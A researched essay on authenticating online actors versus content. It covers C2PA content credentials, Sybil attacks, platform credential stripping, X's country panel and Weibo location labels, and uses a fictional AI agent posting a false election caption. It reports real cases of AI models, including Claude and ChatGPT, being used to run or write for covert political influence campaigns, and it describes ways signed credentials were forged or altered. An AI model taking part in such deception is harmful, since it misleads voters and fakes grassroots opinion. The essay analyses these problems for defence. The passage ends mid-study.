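# Authenticating the Actor Rather Than the Content for AI Agents Online

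## Two questions: where a file came from and who is acting

Two broad ways to decide whether to trust something online are to check where a file came from and to check who is acting. For a photograph, the first means finding out what made it and whether anyone has altered it since. The second means finding out whether the account that posted it belongs to the person it appears to belong to. The best-known tool for checking files is the content credential, a signed record attached to a media file that gives the file's origin and edit history. Its format comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). An actor signal is evidence about who or what is acting online, such as the age of an account, a confirmed phone number, a passport check or an anonymous proof that the account holder is human.

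The actor may also be an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to act online towards a goal, with little or no step-by-step direction. An agent can browse, fill in forms, write posts and answer replies. Some agents identify themselves to the sites they visit, and others pass as people. The old tests for telling agents from people are failing. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) already judged CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep programs out, inadequate against sophisticated AI.

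### The Ohio account

Suppose an account on a social network describes its owner as a voter in Columbus, Ohio. A week before an election, it posts a genuine photograph of two county workers loading ballot boxes into a van at night. A local news photographer took the picture with a camera that signs its photographs, and the signature is valid. The caption falsely claims, "They're driving our votes to the dump." The workers were taking the boxes to the county's counting centre, as they do at every election. An AI agent runs the account for someone abroad, and it wrote the caption.

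The example is fictional, but its parts resemble real cases. Four days before the November 2026 US midterms, ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) described similar false voters, which the research firm Graphika had tracked down. A 2025 case in the AI Incident Database involved an agent, or something close to one. Anthropic's model Claude decided when a network of fake political accounts on Facebook and X would comment, like or reshare. A researcher interviewed for Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026) worries that agents can now run a whole campaign, from reconnaissance to distribution.

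Such accounts may not change any votes. Darren Linvill, who studies the Chinese network at Clemson University, told the Associated Press that it had no chance of tipping a real political conversation, because it is "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". That is a fair point about this network, but it is less reassuring about future ones, because language models are good at writing fluent American English.

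### Checking the file

Checking the Ohio photograph relies on a digital signature, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's standard, explains in fairly plain terms. The signer has a pair of matching keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The private key stays secret, in this case inside the camera, while the public key can be shared with anyone.

To sign the picture, the camera first runs it through a hash function, which condenses any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one pixel changes the hash. The camera then combines the hash with its private key to produce the signature. A person who receives the picture recomputes the hash and enters it, along with the signature and the public key, into a checking procedure that returns yes or no. A yes means that the file has not changed since signing and that the signer held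 the private key. A thief who copies the key can also produce a valid signature, which is why NIST says the security of signatures depends on keeping the private key secret.

A public key doesn't include its owner's name, so a certification authority issues a certificate, a short document that states whose key it is and that the authority signs with its own key. C2PA compares this to the system for secure websites, in which an authority checks that an applicant controls a web address before issuing a certificate for it, and each browser holds a list of the authorities it accepts. Content credentials also have a trust list. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the authorities on it issue certificates to cameras and programs that conform to the standard, and the checking software traces each certificate back to an authority on the list. A certification authority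 is one kind of issuer, which is any body that checks a fact and vouches for it with a credential. The relying site is the website or platform that receives the credential and acts on it.

The check works as it should and the Ohio photograph passes every step, even though the post is a lie. The hash matches, the signature is valid, the certificate leads back to the trust list, and the recorded time and place are correct.

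C2PA states in its own explainer that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication (is this a real photograph?) from verification (is what people say about it correct?). In its example, proving that a picture of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel is real does not show whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile. Reporters had to ask weapons experts about that, just as someone in the Columbus case would have to call the county.

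The signature also doesn't identify the account that posted the file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust in a credential on the signer's identity, and the signer here is a photographer's camera. A platform could compare the signer with the poster, and C2PA suggests this for news video, where a match shows that the footage came from the outlet that posted it. For ordinary users, a mismatch means very little because people often share other people's pictures.

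The lie is in the caption, and plain text usually carries no credential. The C2PA standard now defines three ways to add one to text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. One of them hides the credential in a string of invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, objected that this use of the characters breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. Even if the method catches on, an agent can leave the credential off its caption. A caption that did carry one would show which program signed the words, but not where the van was going.

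This gap matters because so much online influence consists of text or simple engagement. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts for a covert campaign against American data centers. Claude's likes and reshares in the 2025 case created no new file to sign.

### Checking the actor

"Who is acting?" can have three different answers when the actor is an agent. The agent is the software that posts. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent's software and infrastructure. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, in this case the someone abroad. The operator and the principal may be the same or different. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) points to a commercial market in which private sellers run influence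 campaigns for clients at remarkably low cost. In that market, a signal that correctly identifies the operator reveals the contractor but not the client.

It also matters how the relying site got a signal. A declared signal is one the actor states and nobody checks, such as the words "Columbus, Ohio" on the profile. An inferred signal is one the platform works out itself, for example when the account's connections suggest that it is probably in another country. An attested signal is one a third party vouches for, as when a phone company confirms that a number belongs to an American subscriber. An agent's label identifying itself as an agent is only declared unless somebody else vouches for it. *VET Your Agent* (2025) points out that early proposals for such labels were voluntary and had no formal security guarantees.

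Attested signals are usually the strongest of these, but they can remain in place after the facts behind them change. Graphika found an account with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture and had begun posting pro-China material and divisive content about the United States. The firm couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its original owner had sold it or otherwise lost control. If the original owner had earned a badge, it would have looked just as valid after the account changed hands.

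### One actor, many accounts

An agent that can pose as one Ohio voter can pose as a thousand. When one actor poses as many, it is called a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed why this is so hard to prevent in peer-to-peer networks, where a computer might store copies of its data with several strangers in case one of them proves faulty or hostile. That precaution is worthless if the strangers are all one machine using different names.

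If there is no outside authority to ask, the only direct way to tell that two strangers are distinct is to set a task that one of them could not do alone. In Douceur's example, the checker sends a random number *y*, and the stranger must find values *x* and *z* such that the hash of *x*, *y* and *z* strung together ends in *n* zeros. The stranger can only find them by trial and error, and the work grows in proportion to 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Checking an answer takes the same short time whatever *n* is.

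The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to solve, so an attacker with ρ times the resources of that machine can present ρ identities. If the checker tests newcomers one after another rather than all at once, the attacker can reuse the same hardware for each test and present any number of identities. Vouching doesn't solve the problem either, because if *q* existing members are enough to admit a newcomer, *q* colluding members can admit as many fakes as they like. Douceur concluded that in any large system only a trusted authority can guarantee that each identity belongs to a different entity.

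A social network has an owner who could play that part, so the proof does not show that platforms are helpless. But a thousand accounts vouching for one another, by following and liking, are still not evidence of a thousand people. The platform needs something from outside that is hard to get in bulk.

An actor's identifier doesn't have to be a real name. A pseudonym stays the same over time without showing who is behind it, and Douceur notes that the hash of a public key makes a good one because only the holder of the matching private key can use it. But anyone can generate a new pair of keys in moments, so signatures can show that today's actor is the same as yesterday's but not that two actors are different people.

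Pseudonyms also vary in linkability, the degree to which someone can trace two actions to the same actor. If a person uses the same pseudonym on a health forum and a dating site, the two sites can link that person's activity. Some linkability is useful because a site has to recognise returning users to keep banned ones out. Adler and colleagues want to allow it within each site but prevent it between sites. Their personhood credential, limited to one per person, gives its holder a different pseudonym at each site, and the sites could not link those pseudonyms even by pooling records with the issuer.

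### Four questions for any signal

Signals as different as a signed photograph and a phone number are easier to compare if one asks the same things of each:

1. **What does it claim?** Often this is less than people assume.
2. **Who vouches for it?** It may be the actor, the platform, an issuer or nobody.
3. **What is the cheapest way round it?** The answer is rarely to break the cryptography.
4. **What does it reveal?** Honest users pay this price too.

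The credential on the Ohio photograph is a claim that a particular camera took the picture and that nobody has changed it since, and a certification authority vouches for the camera. The easiest way around it is to leave the picture unchanged and type a false caption underneath. The credential can also reveal sensitive information. Schellmann and colleagues report fears in newsrooms that a photograph's full record could give away the location of a reporter or an anonymous source. The "Columbus, Ohio" on the profile does worse on the middle two questions, since only the account holder vouches for it and faking it takes a few keystrokes, but better on the last, because it reveals only what its author chose to type.

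The third question is about cost, because attackers can beat any signal. Schroeder and colleagues describe defence as an arms race in which the realistic aim is to make attacks more expensive and discovery more likely. A check that adds a dollar to the cost of each fake account will hardly deter someone who needs one account, but it might deter someone who needs a hundred thousand. The fourth question is about harm to legitimate users. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-identity rules may deter bots but also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who need anonymity to speak safely.

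### Accounts or files?

The best-known recent call to look harder at accounts came from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. In a post on 31 December 2025, which The Keyword's *Adam Mosseri says AI is changing real content on Instagram* summarises, he argued that trust will come to depend on who is sharing something rather than on what it looks like. BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content* reprints passages in which he says that labelling content is only part of the solution and that users need context about the account: "Where is the account? When was it created? What else have they posted?"

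Mosseri's post also proposed that camera makers sign pictures at the moment of capture, because he expected marking real media to be more practical than chasing fakes. Engadget's *Instagram chief* took this as an admission of defeat that hands Meta's problem to the camera industry. om.co's *Who decides what's real in the age of AI* (2026) warned that a platform that ranks people by credibility is deciding what counts as real, and that its audience may not accept it as the judge. This concern applies particularly to actor signals.

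Schroeder and colleagues make a more careful case, focused on the "swarm", a set of AI-controlled personas that keep persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal, vary their tone and adapt to replies. People form opinions partly by watching what others seem to think, but a crowd's judgement is useful only if its members judge independently. Someone controlling a thousand personas can fake that independence without forging any files. The article therefore recommends checking for "authentic, independent actors" rather than for true statements, which also spares platforms from ruling on what is true.

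I̶t is a good argument with some holes in it.

The paper concedes that real grassroots movements also come in sudden, coordinated bursts, and that attackers will train swarms to imitate them. The evidence of harm is also weaker than the warning. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, one percent of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper responds that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back human-run operations, which is plausible but still a forecast. And a real voter in Columbus, with a passport and one account, could post the same photograph with the same false caption without triggering any actor signal.

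In other cases, the file is the problem. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that weeks before the midterms, deepfake videos showed celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats, and that US intelligence attributed the videos to Russia. A viewer wants to know whether the celebrity actually said those words. Facts about the account that posted the video help only indirectly, and they are lost once someone else downloads and reposts it.

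Defenders of content credentials mostly make modest claims for them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends using them first where authenticity matters most, such as in official announcements, election information and court evidence. A valid credential can raise confidence in the file that carries it, but a missing credential doesn't show whether a file is authentic. In an EBU report (2025), European broadcasters similarly call for trusted sources to sign their material and for journalists to have better tools for checking everything else.

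## Content credentials: how a signed file history works and fails

The signature on the Ohio photograph belongs to a larger package called a manifest, which the camera writes into the image file. As C2PA (2025) explains, a manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. For this photograph, the steps would run as follows:

1. The camera writes the assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as how, when and where the camera took it. The standard defines 20 kinds and lets companies add their own. Every manifest must include a list of actions (such as "created" or "edited") and a hash of the picture.
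2. The camera gathers the assertions into a claim, which contains a hash of each one.
3. The camera signs the claim with its private key and attaches its certificate.
4. If the camera is online, it obtains a time-stamp, a signed note from an outside authority showing that the manifest existed at that moment.
5. Later, a checking program called a validator recomputes the hashes, tests the signature and traces the certificate to the trust list.

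If the newspaper crops the picture, its editing program adds a new manifest that lists the crop as an action and the original photograph as a "parent". A reader can then trace the picture's history back to the camera, as long as every program that handled the file supports the standard.

### One changed pixel

The hash ties the manifest to this particular picture. As a simplified example, take a picture of four grey pixels with brightness values of 200, 13, 77 and 140. A toy hash multiplies each value by its position, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The sum is 200 + 26 + 231 + 560 = 1,017, so the camera records the remainder, 47. If someone brightens the third pixel from 77 to 78, the sum becomes 1,020 and the remainder 50. The check fails because the validator's 50 doesn't match the recorded 47.

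The toy hash is easy to defeat. Darkening the first pixel from 200 to 197 brings the sum back to 1,017, so the altered picture passes. Real credentials use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

A forger could instead change the recorded 47 to 50. But the assertion would then no longer match its hash in the claim, and correcting the claim would break the signature. The forger would have to discard the manifest and sign a new one, which would pass as trusted only if the signing certificate led back to the trust list.

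### What the viewer sees

Most people never see content credentials. A reader usually needs a browser extension to see that a picture has one, according to IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry. LinkedIn is an exception, because it puts a "cr" pin on the picture that readers can click to see which tool made the picture and who owns the signing certificate. But the copy LinkedIn displays no longer contains the credential, so readers can't check it with another validator.

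### Recovering a lost record

C2PA has a backup for files that lose their manifests. The maker stores a copy of the manifest in an online database, and a validator can find it with a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is an identifier hidden in the picture, too faint for people to notice. Software calculates a fingerprint from the picture's content without changing the picture. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint is meant to stay much the same when someone shrinks or recompresses the file. Because fingerprints find near matches, C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

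IPTC says both methods can survive cropping and screenshots but sometimes miss a real match or report a false one. Watermarks also depend on secrecy, because if a company publishes its method, others can work out how to remove the mark. For this reason, IPTC considers Adobe's open system, TrustMark, useful only against accidental loss. Google keeps the method behind its SynthID watermark private, and OpenAI has said it will use SynthID too.

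A recovered record is also less trustworthy than one still inside its file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites research showing that an attacker can make a fake picture whose watermark or fingerprint matches someone else's record, so that the fake is linked to a genuine history.

### What a valid credential shows

If every check passes, someone or something with access to a certified key signed the manifest, and nobody has since changed the parts of the file that the hash covers.

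Those parts may not include everything. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves a photograph's GPS location outside the hash. The standard allows such gaps so that people can remove sensitive details later. The researchers changed the location in a signed Pixel photograph, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. If the Ohio photographer had used that phone, the agent could have changed the ballot van's recorded location to another county.

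The assertions are also only as reliable as the signer. A validator can confirm that the camera's clock read 9:14 pm when the camera signed the picture, but not that the clock was right. The caption sits outside the file, so no check covers it.

### Platforms remove the record

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a content credential and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. One clip can't establish a failure rate, but the result suggests that removing credentials was normal practice in October 2025.

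A file can lose its content credentials by accident. Platforms resize and recompress uploads, and older software often discards or corrupts the manifest in the process. IPTC calls the records "removable by design" because many legitimate tools strip metadata and might break if they were forced to keep it.

A platform can still read the credential before discarding it and then add its own label to the post. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has twice tested whether platforms do this. In October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, an Indicator reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms.

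The results depended heavily on which tags each platform could read. Google and OpenAI use a content credential to label a picture as AI-generated, while Meta uses an older metadata field (IPTC, 2026).

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, but not Meta's output |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's tags, but not Google's more complex credentials |
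| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's images; it appears not to read content credentials |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one company's output, which is probably why both scored two thirds. A different mix of tools would have produced different scores, so the percentages don't measure how much AI content gets labeled overall. The true figure is probably lower, because people who want to deceive can choose tools that add no tag.

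Indicator found that even Meta, which helps run C2PA as a member of its steering committee, didn't seem to be adding content credentials to images and videos from its own AI site. Meta's Oversight Board (2026), which reviews the company's content decisions, has also voiced concern about reports of inconsistent use.

### Most files never had one

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports on a crawl that checks website images for manifests. By 1 July 2026, the crawl had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen of the 15 passed validation, one had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate. Four came from IPTC's own website. The signers were OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and Canva, none of which makes cameras.

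The crawl isn't a random sample of the web, and the count rose from four images in May. But even if the share grew tenfold, about 98% of the images would have no credential, so for now a missing credential is almost useless as a warning sign.

AI companies don't mark everything they make, either. The Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor a content credential. This matters for AI agents because they usually reach a model through a developer interface rather than a consumer app.

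### The legal duty to mark AI output

Marking is now a legal duty in the European Union. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, whether it is audio, images, video or text. (Another part of Article 50 covers telling people that they are dealing with an AI.)

An amending law changed the timetable in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that entered the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, and older systems had until 2 December 2026. Both dates have passed. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

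Article 50(2) applies to companies that provide AI systems, so it doesn't stop a platform from removing the mark. California's AI Transparency Act has applied to large AI providers since August 2026, and an amendment signed in October 2025, AB 853, extends it to large platforms from 1 January 2027. Platforms will have to make information about AI generation or alteration "conspicuously available", as the Post reported.

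These laws would do little about the Ohio post, because the photograph is genuine and whoever runs the agent can remove any AI mark from the caption.

### False pictures with valid signatures

In August 2025, Nikon introduced content credentials on its Z6 III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Adam Horshack, a photographer, found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. The camera would sign the combined picture as authentic even if one of the originals had no credential. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, nine days after launch, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported.

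The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but existing users could keep signing as long as they didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's online service. Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a passenger jet. The signature was genuine because the camera made it with its own key.

Nikon responded by announcing that it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the service. This left honest customers' real photographs without proof of origin, and it didn't reliably stop the fake. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that validators could check for revoked certificates but didn't do so by default, so Horshack's pictures failed only when someone turned the check on.

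Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. When they tested the forged picture months later, Adobe's validator still marked the signature valid. Another approved validator marked it invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

This gap exists partly because of privacy. C2PA makes the revocation check optional and allows it only as a live query about one certificate, which can reveal to the certification authority whose work someone is examining. It forbids the older method, in which a program downloads a full list of revoked certificates and searches it privately. Golaszewski and colleagues argue convincingly that the older method protects privacy better and that C2PA should make checking compulsory.

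Better camera security doesn't necessarily prevent fakes from being signed. The Pixel Camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA currently offers, and it keeps its key in a protected chip. Yet Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, produced an AI-generated image with a valid signature from that app. An attacker with full control of the phone can make the chip sign any file, so Buchanan didn't need to steal the key. He also made a fake video that YouTube labeled "captured with a camera", though the label later disappeared.

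An attacker can also use an ordinary camera to photograph a fake displayed on a screen, without hacking anything. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a 3D check that, according to the company, can distinguish a real scene from a flat screen.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on content credentials for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. They replaced a picture's time-stamp without any validator detecting the change. They also found that an image from an Arizona election office's trial had stopped passing validation within a year, although the file hadn't changed.

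In its 2025 explainer, which came out before this study, C2PA blames some problems on products that implement the standard badly. It says makers can add a later time-stamp to keep a record valid after its certificate expires, and points to a product certification programme. Golaszewski and colleagues answer that certification relies largely on companies' self-reporting and that some of the flaws are in the standard itself. IPTC says recent versions have fixed the early problems. The researchers agree that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but say version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They have the stronger case because they give examples of altered files that still pass validation.

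These flaws look fixable, since compulsory revocation checks and securely attached time-stamps are ordinary engineering. It is much harder to guarantee that nobody will ever trick a camera or take over a phone.

### Do people notice and understand the labels?

The best evidence for the labels comes from *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues. Their online experiment in the United States, Britain and Norway had 6,114 participants, according to FORRT's *C2PA provenance labels and trust in digital news*. Showing people an image's C2PA information made the image seem more transparent and credible and increased trust in the news source.

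That is encouraging for publishers, but readers who trust content more don't necessarily judge it more accurately. A label that makes a photograph more credible might also lead readers to believe a false caption beneath it.

People may also not notice such labels outside an experiment. Forstner, Lysova and colleagues observed in *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System* that little was known about whether users engage with or understand them. Few people get the chance to see the labels, because most platforms hide or discard the records.

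Researchers know more about labels that identify AI content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes a comparison of ten label designs. Every label led people to believe the content was AI-generated or edited, but none changed how much they engaged with it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that gave only the AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and warnings were better suited to discouraging sharing.

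Partial labelling can backfire as well. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found no clear sign, in brain responses or eye movements, that participants could tell real faces from synthetic ones. People who can't see the difference have to rely on labels, and the study cites earlier work by Pennycook and colleagues showing that people often treat content without a warning as verified. If so, the third of AI items that even LinkedIn and Pinterest failed to label may look more believable than they would on a site with no labels.

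### Adding a name to the file

Early versions of the C2PA standard let a manifest identify the people involved in making a file. Version 2.0 removed this in January 2024 to separate how a file was made from who made it, and hardware and software now sign the manifests. In February 2024, another body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), began developing an optional way to identify people again.

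An identity assertion is an extra statement inside the manifest in which a named person or organisation vouches for their role in the file. When a news publisher uses one, the editing tool signs the manifest with its own certificate, and the publisher signs the identity assertion with a second certificate. IPTC says the publisher's certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. A validator can then look for the publisher on IPTC's list of verified news publishers. IPTC confirms that those on the list publish news, but doesn't judge whether the news is true.

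Individuals can use an intermediary instead. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how the intermediary collects evidence of a person's identity from social media accounts or document-checking companies, verifies it and issues a credential tied to one file. The assertion can also name software, so in principle it could identify an AI agent.

The identity assertion combines the two approaches by storing an actor signal inside a file. It could show that an Ohio newspaper vouches for the photograph of the ballot boxes, even after strangers repost it, as long as the record survives. But it wouldn't identify the account that reposted it. The agent has no reason to add its own assertion, and the standard doesn't require one.

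An attacker might also try to copy a valid identity assertion into another file, making a victim appear responsible for something they never made. CAWG's specification requires systems to prevent this.

### The privacy objections

The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, worries about how much information the records can contain and who can read it. A camera may automatically add its exact location, the time and device details. The public sees a short label, but every company that handles the file could read any data that hasn't been removed.

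C2PA lets people redact some details, including location, but not the list of edits. The manifest records that something was redacted and usually what kind of information is missing. A technical expert who tested the system for election observers warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata", because a record can identify a particular phone and its owner.

C2PA acknowledges some of these dangers in its own study of possible harms, which the Forum quotes. A government could issue signing certificates to its citizens, require journalists to use them and then trace what they publish. Keeping identity optional offers little protection if a government or employer requires it.

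C2PA's 2025 explainer answers part of the Forum's criticism without naming the Forum. It describes the system as opt-in and says that people can still trust a file with gaps in its history based on its most recent signer.

IPTC recommends a practical version of this for newsrooms. Before publication, the newsroom deletes all the existing records and signs a new one containing only the facts it is willing to vouch for. A source can then prove who they are to the newsroom without revealing it to the public. Paul Reinitz, a consultant whom IPTC quotes, says, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." The compromise is sensible, but readers can no longer trace the file back to the camera and have to trust the newsroom instead.

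The Forum also warns that systems may treat files without credentials as less trustworthy and so penalise the people who made them. This objection is harder to answer because IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that a file might be untrustworthy. If that happens, credentials will be optional in name only, and a witness who removes a record to stay safe will be hard to tell from a forger.

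## Showing where an account is run from

The signed record of the ballot-box photograph cannot show whether the account that posted it is run from "Columbus, Ohio", as its profile suggests. For years, X (formerly Twitter) also gave users little help in checking such locations. It kept a country setting for each account, but an older version of X's *How to change your country settings* described this as "non-public information". The location field on the public profile was optional, and users could enter whatever they liked.

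In November 2025, X began publishing the country it infers an account is run from. Readers can now compare that country with the location declared on the account's profile.

### How X infers a country

The country appears in a panel called "About this account", which opens when someone taps the joining date on a profile. According to Social Media Today, the panel also shows details such as when the account joined and how many times it has changed its username. Hackread's *How To Hide Your Location on X (Twitter) by Switching to Region* explains that the panel also links the account to a country's app store.

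X told users in its help text that it infers the location from their "aggregated IP addresses". An IP address is the number a website uses to send pages back to a visitor. Internet providers hold these numbers in blocks, and databases list the country where each block is in use. If nearly all of an account's connections come from Nigerian addresses, X will presumably place it in Nigeria. X may also receive GPS readings and data on nearby phone masts, but it hasn't said whether these affect the panel.

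"Aggregated" suggests that X pools connections over time. A Canadian who spends a month in Mexico connects through Mexican addresses. Whether the panel then shows Canada or Mexico depends on how far back X looks and how it weighs each connection, which X hasn't published. The panel includes a disclaimer that "recent travel or temporary relocation" can affect the result.

Proxies cause a different kind of error. A proxy is a computer that passes traffic on for somebody else, so the website receives the proxy's address instead of the user's. People commonly get one through a virtual private network (VPN), for privacy as well as for disguise. Privacy Guides' *X (Twitter) Now Shows Your Account's Country/Region* suggests that X has a list of addresses belonging to VPNs and other proxies. When a user's address is on the list, X adds a warning that the country may be wrong.

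The warning is unreliable too. Verma (2025), in *X's New “Account Based In” Warning Is Confusing Users*, describes seeing it on accounts that X had correctly placed in India. Some internet providers automatically send their customers' traffic through proxies, so a user can trigger the warning without doing anything. The message attributes the information to one of X's "partners", and TechRadar's *X could show if you're using a VPN* noted that X hadn't named them. If a proxy were missing from the list, X would show the wrong country without a warning.

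### The first weekend

X launched the panel on 22 November 2025, and users immediately began looking up political accounts. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* reported that an account named @American appeared to be in Pakistan. A pro-Trump account with more than 50,000 followers appeared to be in Nigeria. The digital investigator Benjamin Strick pointed out that several accounts claiming to belong to Trump-supporting women were in Thailand.

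The panel didn't show why these people were posting. Ortutay (2025), in *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed that a lot of MAGA*, thought some might work for governments but that many probably wanted money, since posts that attract attention can earn it. One account with more than 580,000 followers gave its location as "Mar A Lago", while X placed it in "Eastern Europe (Non-EU)". Its operator replied that it was an independent fan page run by "one guy who loves this country". That may be true, since people abroad can sincerely support an American politician, but his profile was still misleading about where he was.

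X made mistakes of its own. At first, the panel also showed the country where each account was created, but X removed this within days because it was wrong for some old accounts, including ones whose owners had signed up through a VPN. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, admitted that some current locations were wrong too, because X had relied on an older process for estimating them. He said an update would make the tool 99.99% accurate. Ortutay noted that nobody outside the company could check this figure. It is also hard to reconcile with X's own warnings about travel and proxies.

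Other errors came from users who shared fake screenshots of the panel. A screenshot is an unsigned image, so it lacks the panel's value as a signal about the actor. One rumour claimed that the US Department of Homeland Security's account was run from Israel. X had never shown a location for that account, because it exempts government accounts with a grey check mark, so a screenshot showing Israel had to be forged. NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, found several more fake screenshots from a single user.

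Linvill, the Clemson researcher, used the panel more cautiously, to add to evidence he already had. He told Michigan Public (2025) that he and his colleagues had long suspected Iran's government of controlling certain accounts that posed as British people discussing Scottish independence. One of these accounts now carried the line "Connected via Iran Android App". This fitted their suspicion, though the line alone wouldn't show who ran the account.

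### China's compulsory labels

Chinese platforms introduced location labels more than three years before X did. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (Yang and Xu, 2025) traces the policy to draft rules from China's internet regulator in October 2021. Officials presented the policy as protection against misinformation and foreign interference. In March 2022, Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, began labelling users who posted about the war in Ukraine. On 28 April, without warning, it extended the labels to every post and comment. The labels show the province for users in China and the country for users abroad. They appear beside the comment itself, so they are much harder to miss than X's panel.

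Yang and Xu monitored 165 government and media accounts and saved the leading comments about every five minutes, before censors could delete them. Comments on international posts by overseas users, the policy's supposed targets, rose from an average of 0.41 to 0.78 per post and then returned to the old level.

Chinese users were the ones who commented less, especially about provinces other than their own. On posts that mentioned a province, comments from people living elsewhere in China fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post. Comments from residents of the province fell from 1.85 to 0.15 but soon recovered.

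Yang and Xu attribute this pattern mainly to hostility between users. In one exchange, a user from Fujian province repeated stereotypes about gangsters in the northeast, and others retaliated with remarks about scammers in Fujian. Discriminatory replies like these became much more common after the labels appeared, and nearly all of them were between people from different provinces. Fear of the state doesn't explain the pattern well, because people have most to fear when they criticise officials where they live.

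Li, Xu and Guo (2026), in *Location, Location, Reaction*, analysed more than 160,000 Weibo comments and found that location labels reduced negative comments under government accounts but increased them under other accounts. Interviews for *Does displaying one's IP location influence users' privacy behavior* suggested that many users saw more drawbacks than benefits in the labels and shared less about themselves. However, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, cite experiments on three Chinese platforms in which the labels reduced cyberbullying, apparently because people cared more about the impression they made.

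These results don't necessarily conflict, since the researchers measured different behaviour in different places. But they show that a location label affects people who never lied about where they live. X's panel could have similar effects. TechyGeeksHome's *Country Filter for X* (2026) promotes a free browser extension that uses the panel to hide posts from countries the user picks. Someone who blocks Nigeria to avoid accounts posing as American will also stop seeing Nigerians who are open about being Nigerian.

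### What the panel did to accounts with the wrong country

Most of the Weibo users in these studies weren't pretending to be somewhere else. Chuai and colleagues examined accounts that might have been, because their claimed location contradicted the panel. They began with 2.9 million user profiles collected before the panel existed, when it had not yet given users a reason to edit their locations. They then used language models to pick out accounts that claimed to be in the United States and showed an interest in its politics.

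The final sample had 8,200 accounts. X placed half of them outside the United States (the mismatched accounts) and half inside it (the matched accounts). The researchers collected 1.3 million original posts and 3.6 million replies from the seven weeks before the launch and the fourteen weeks after it.

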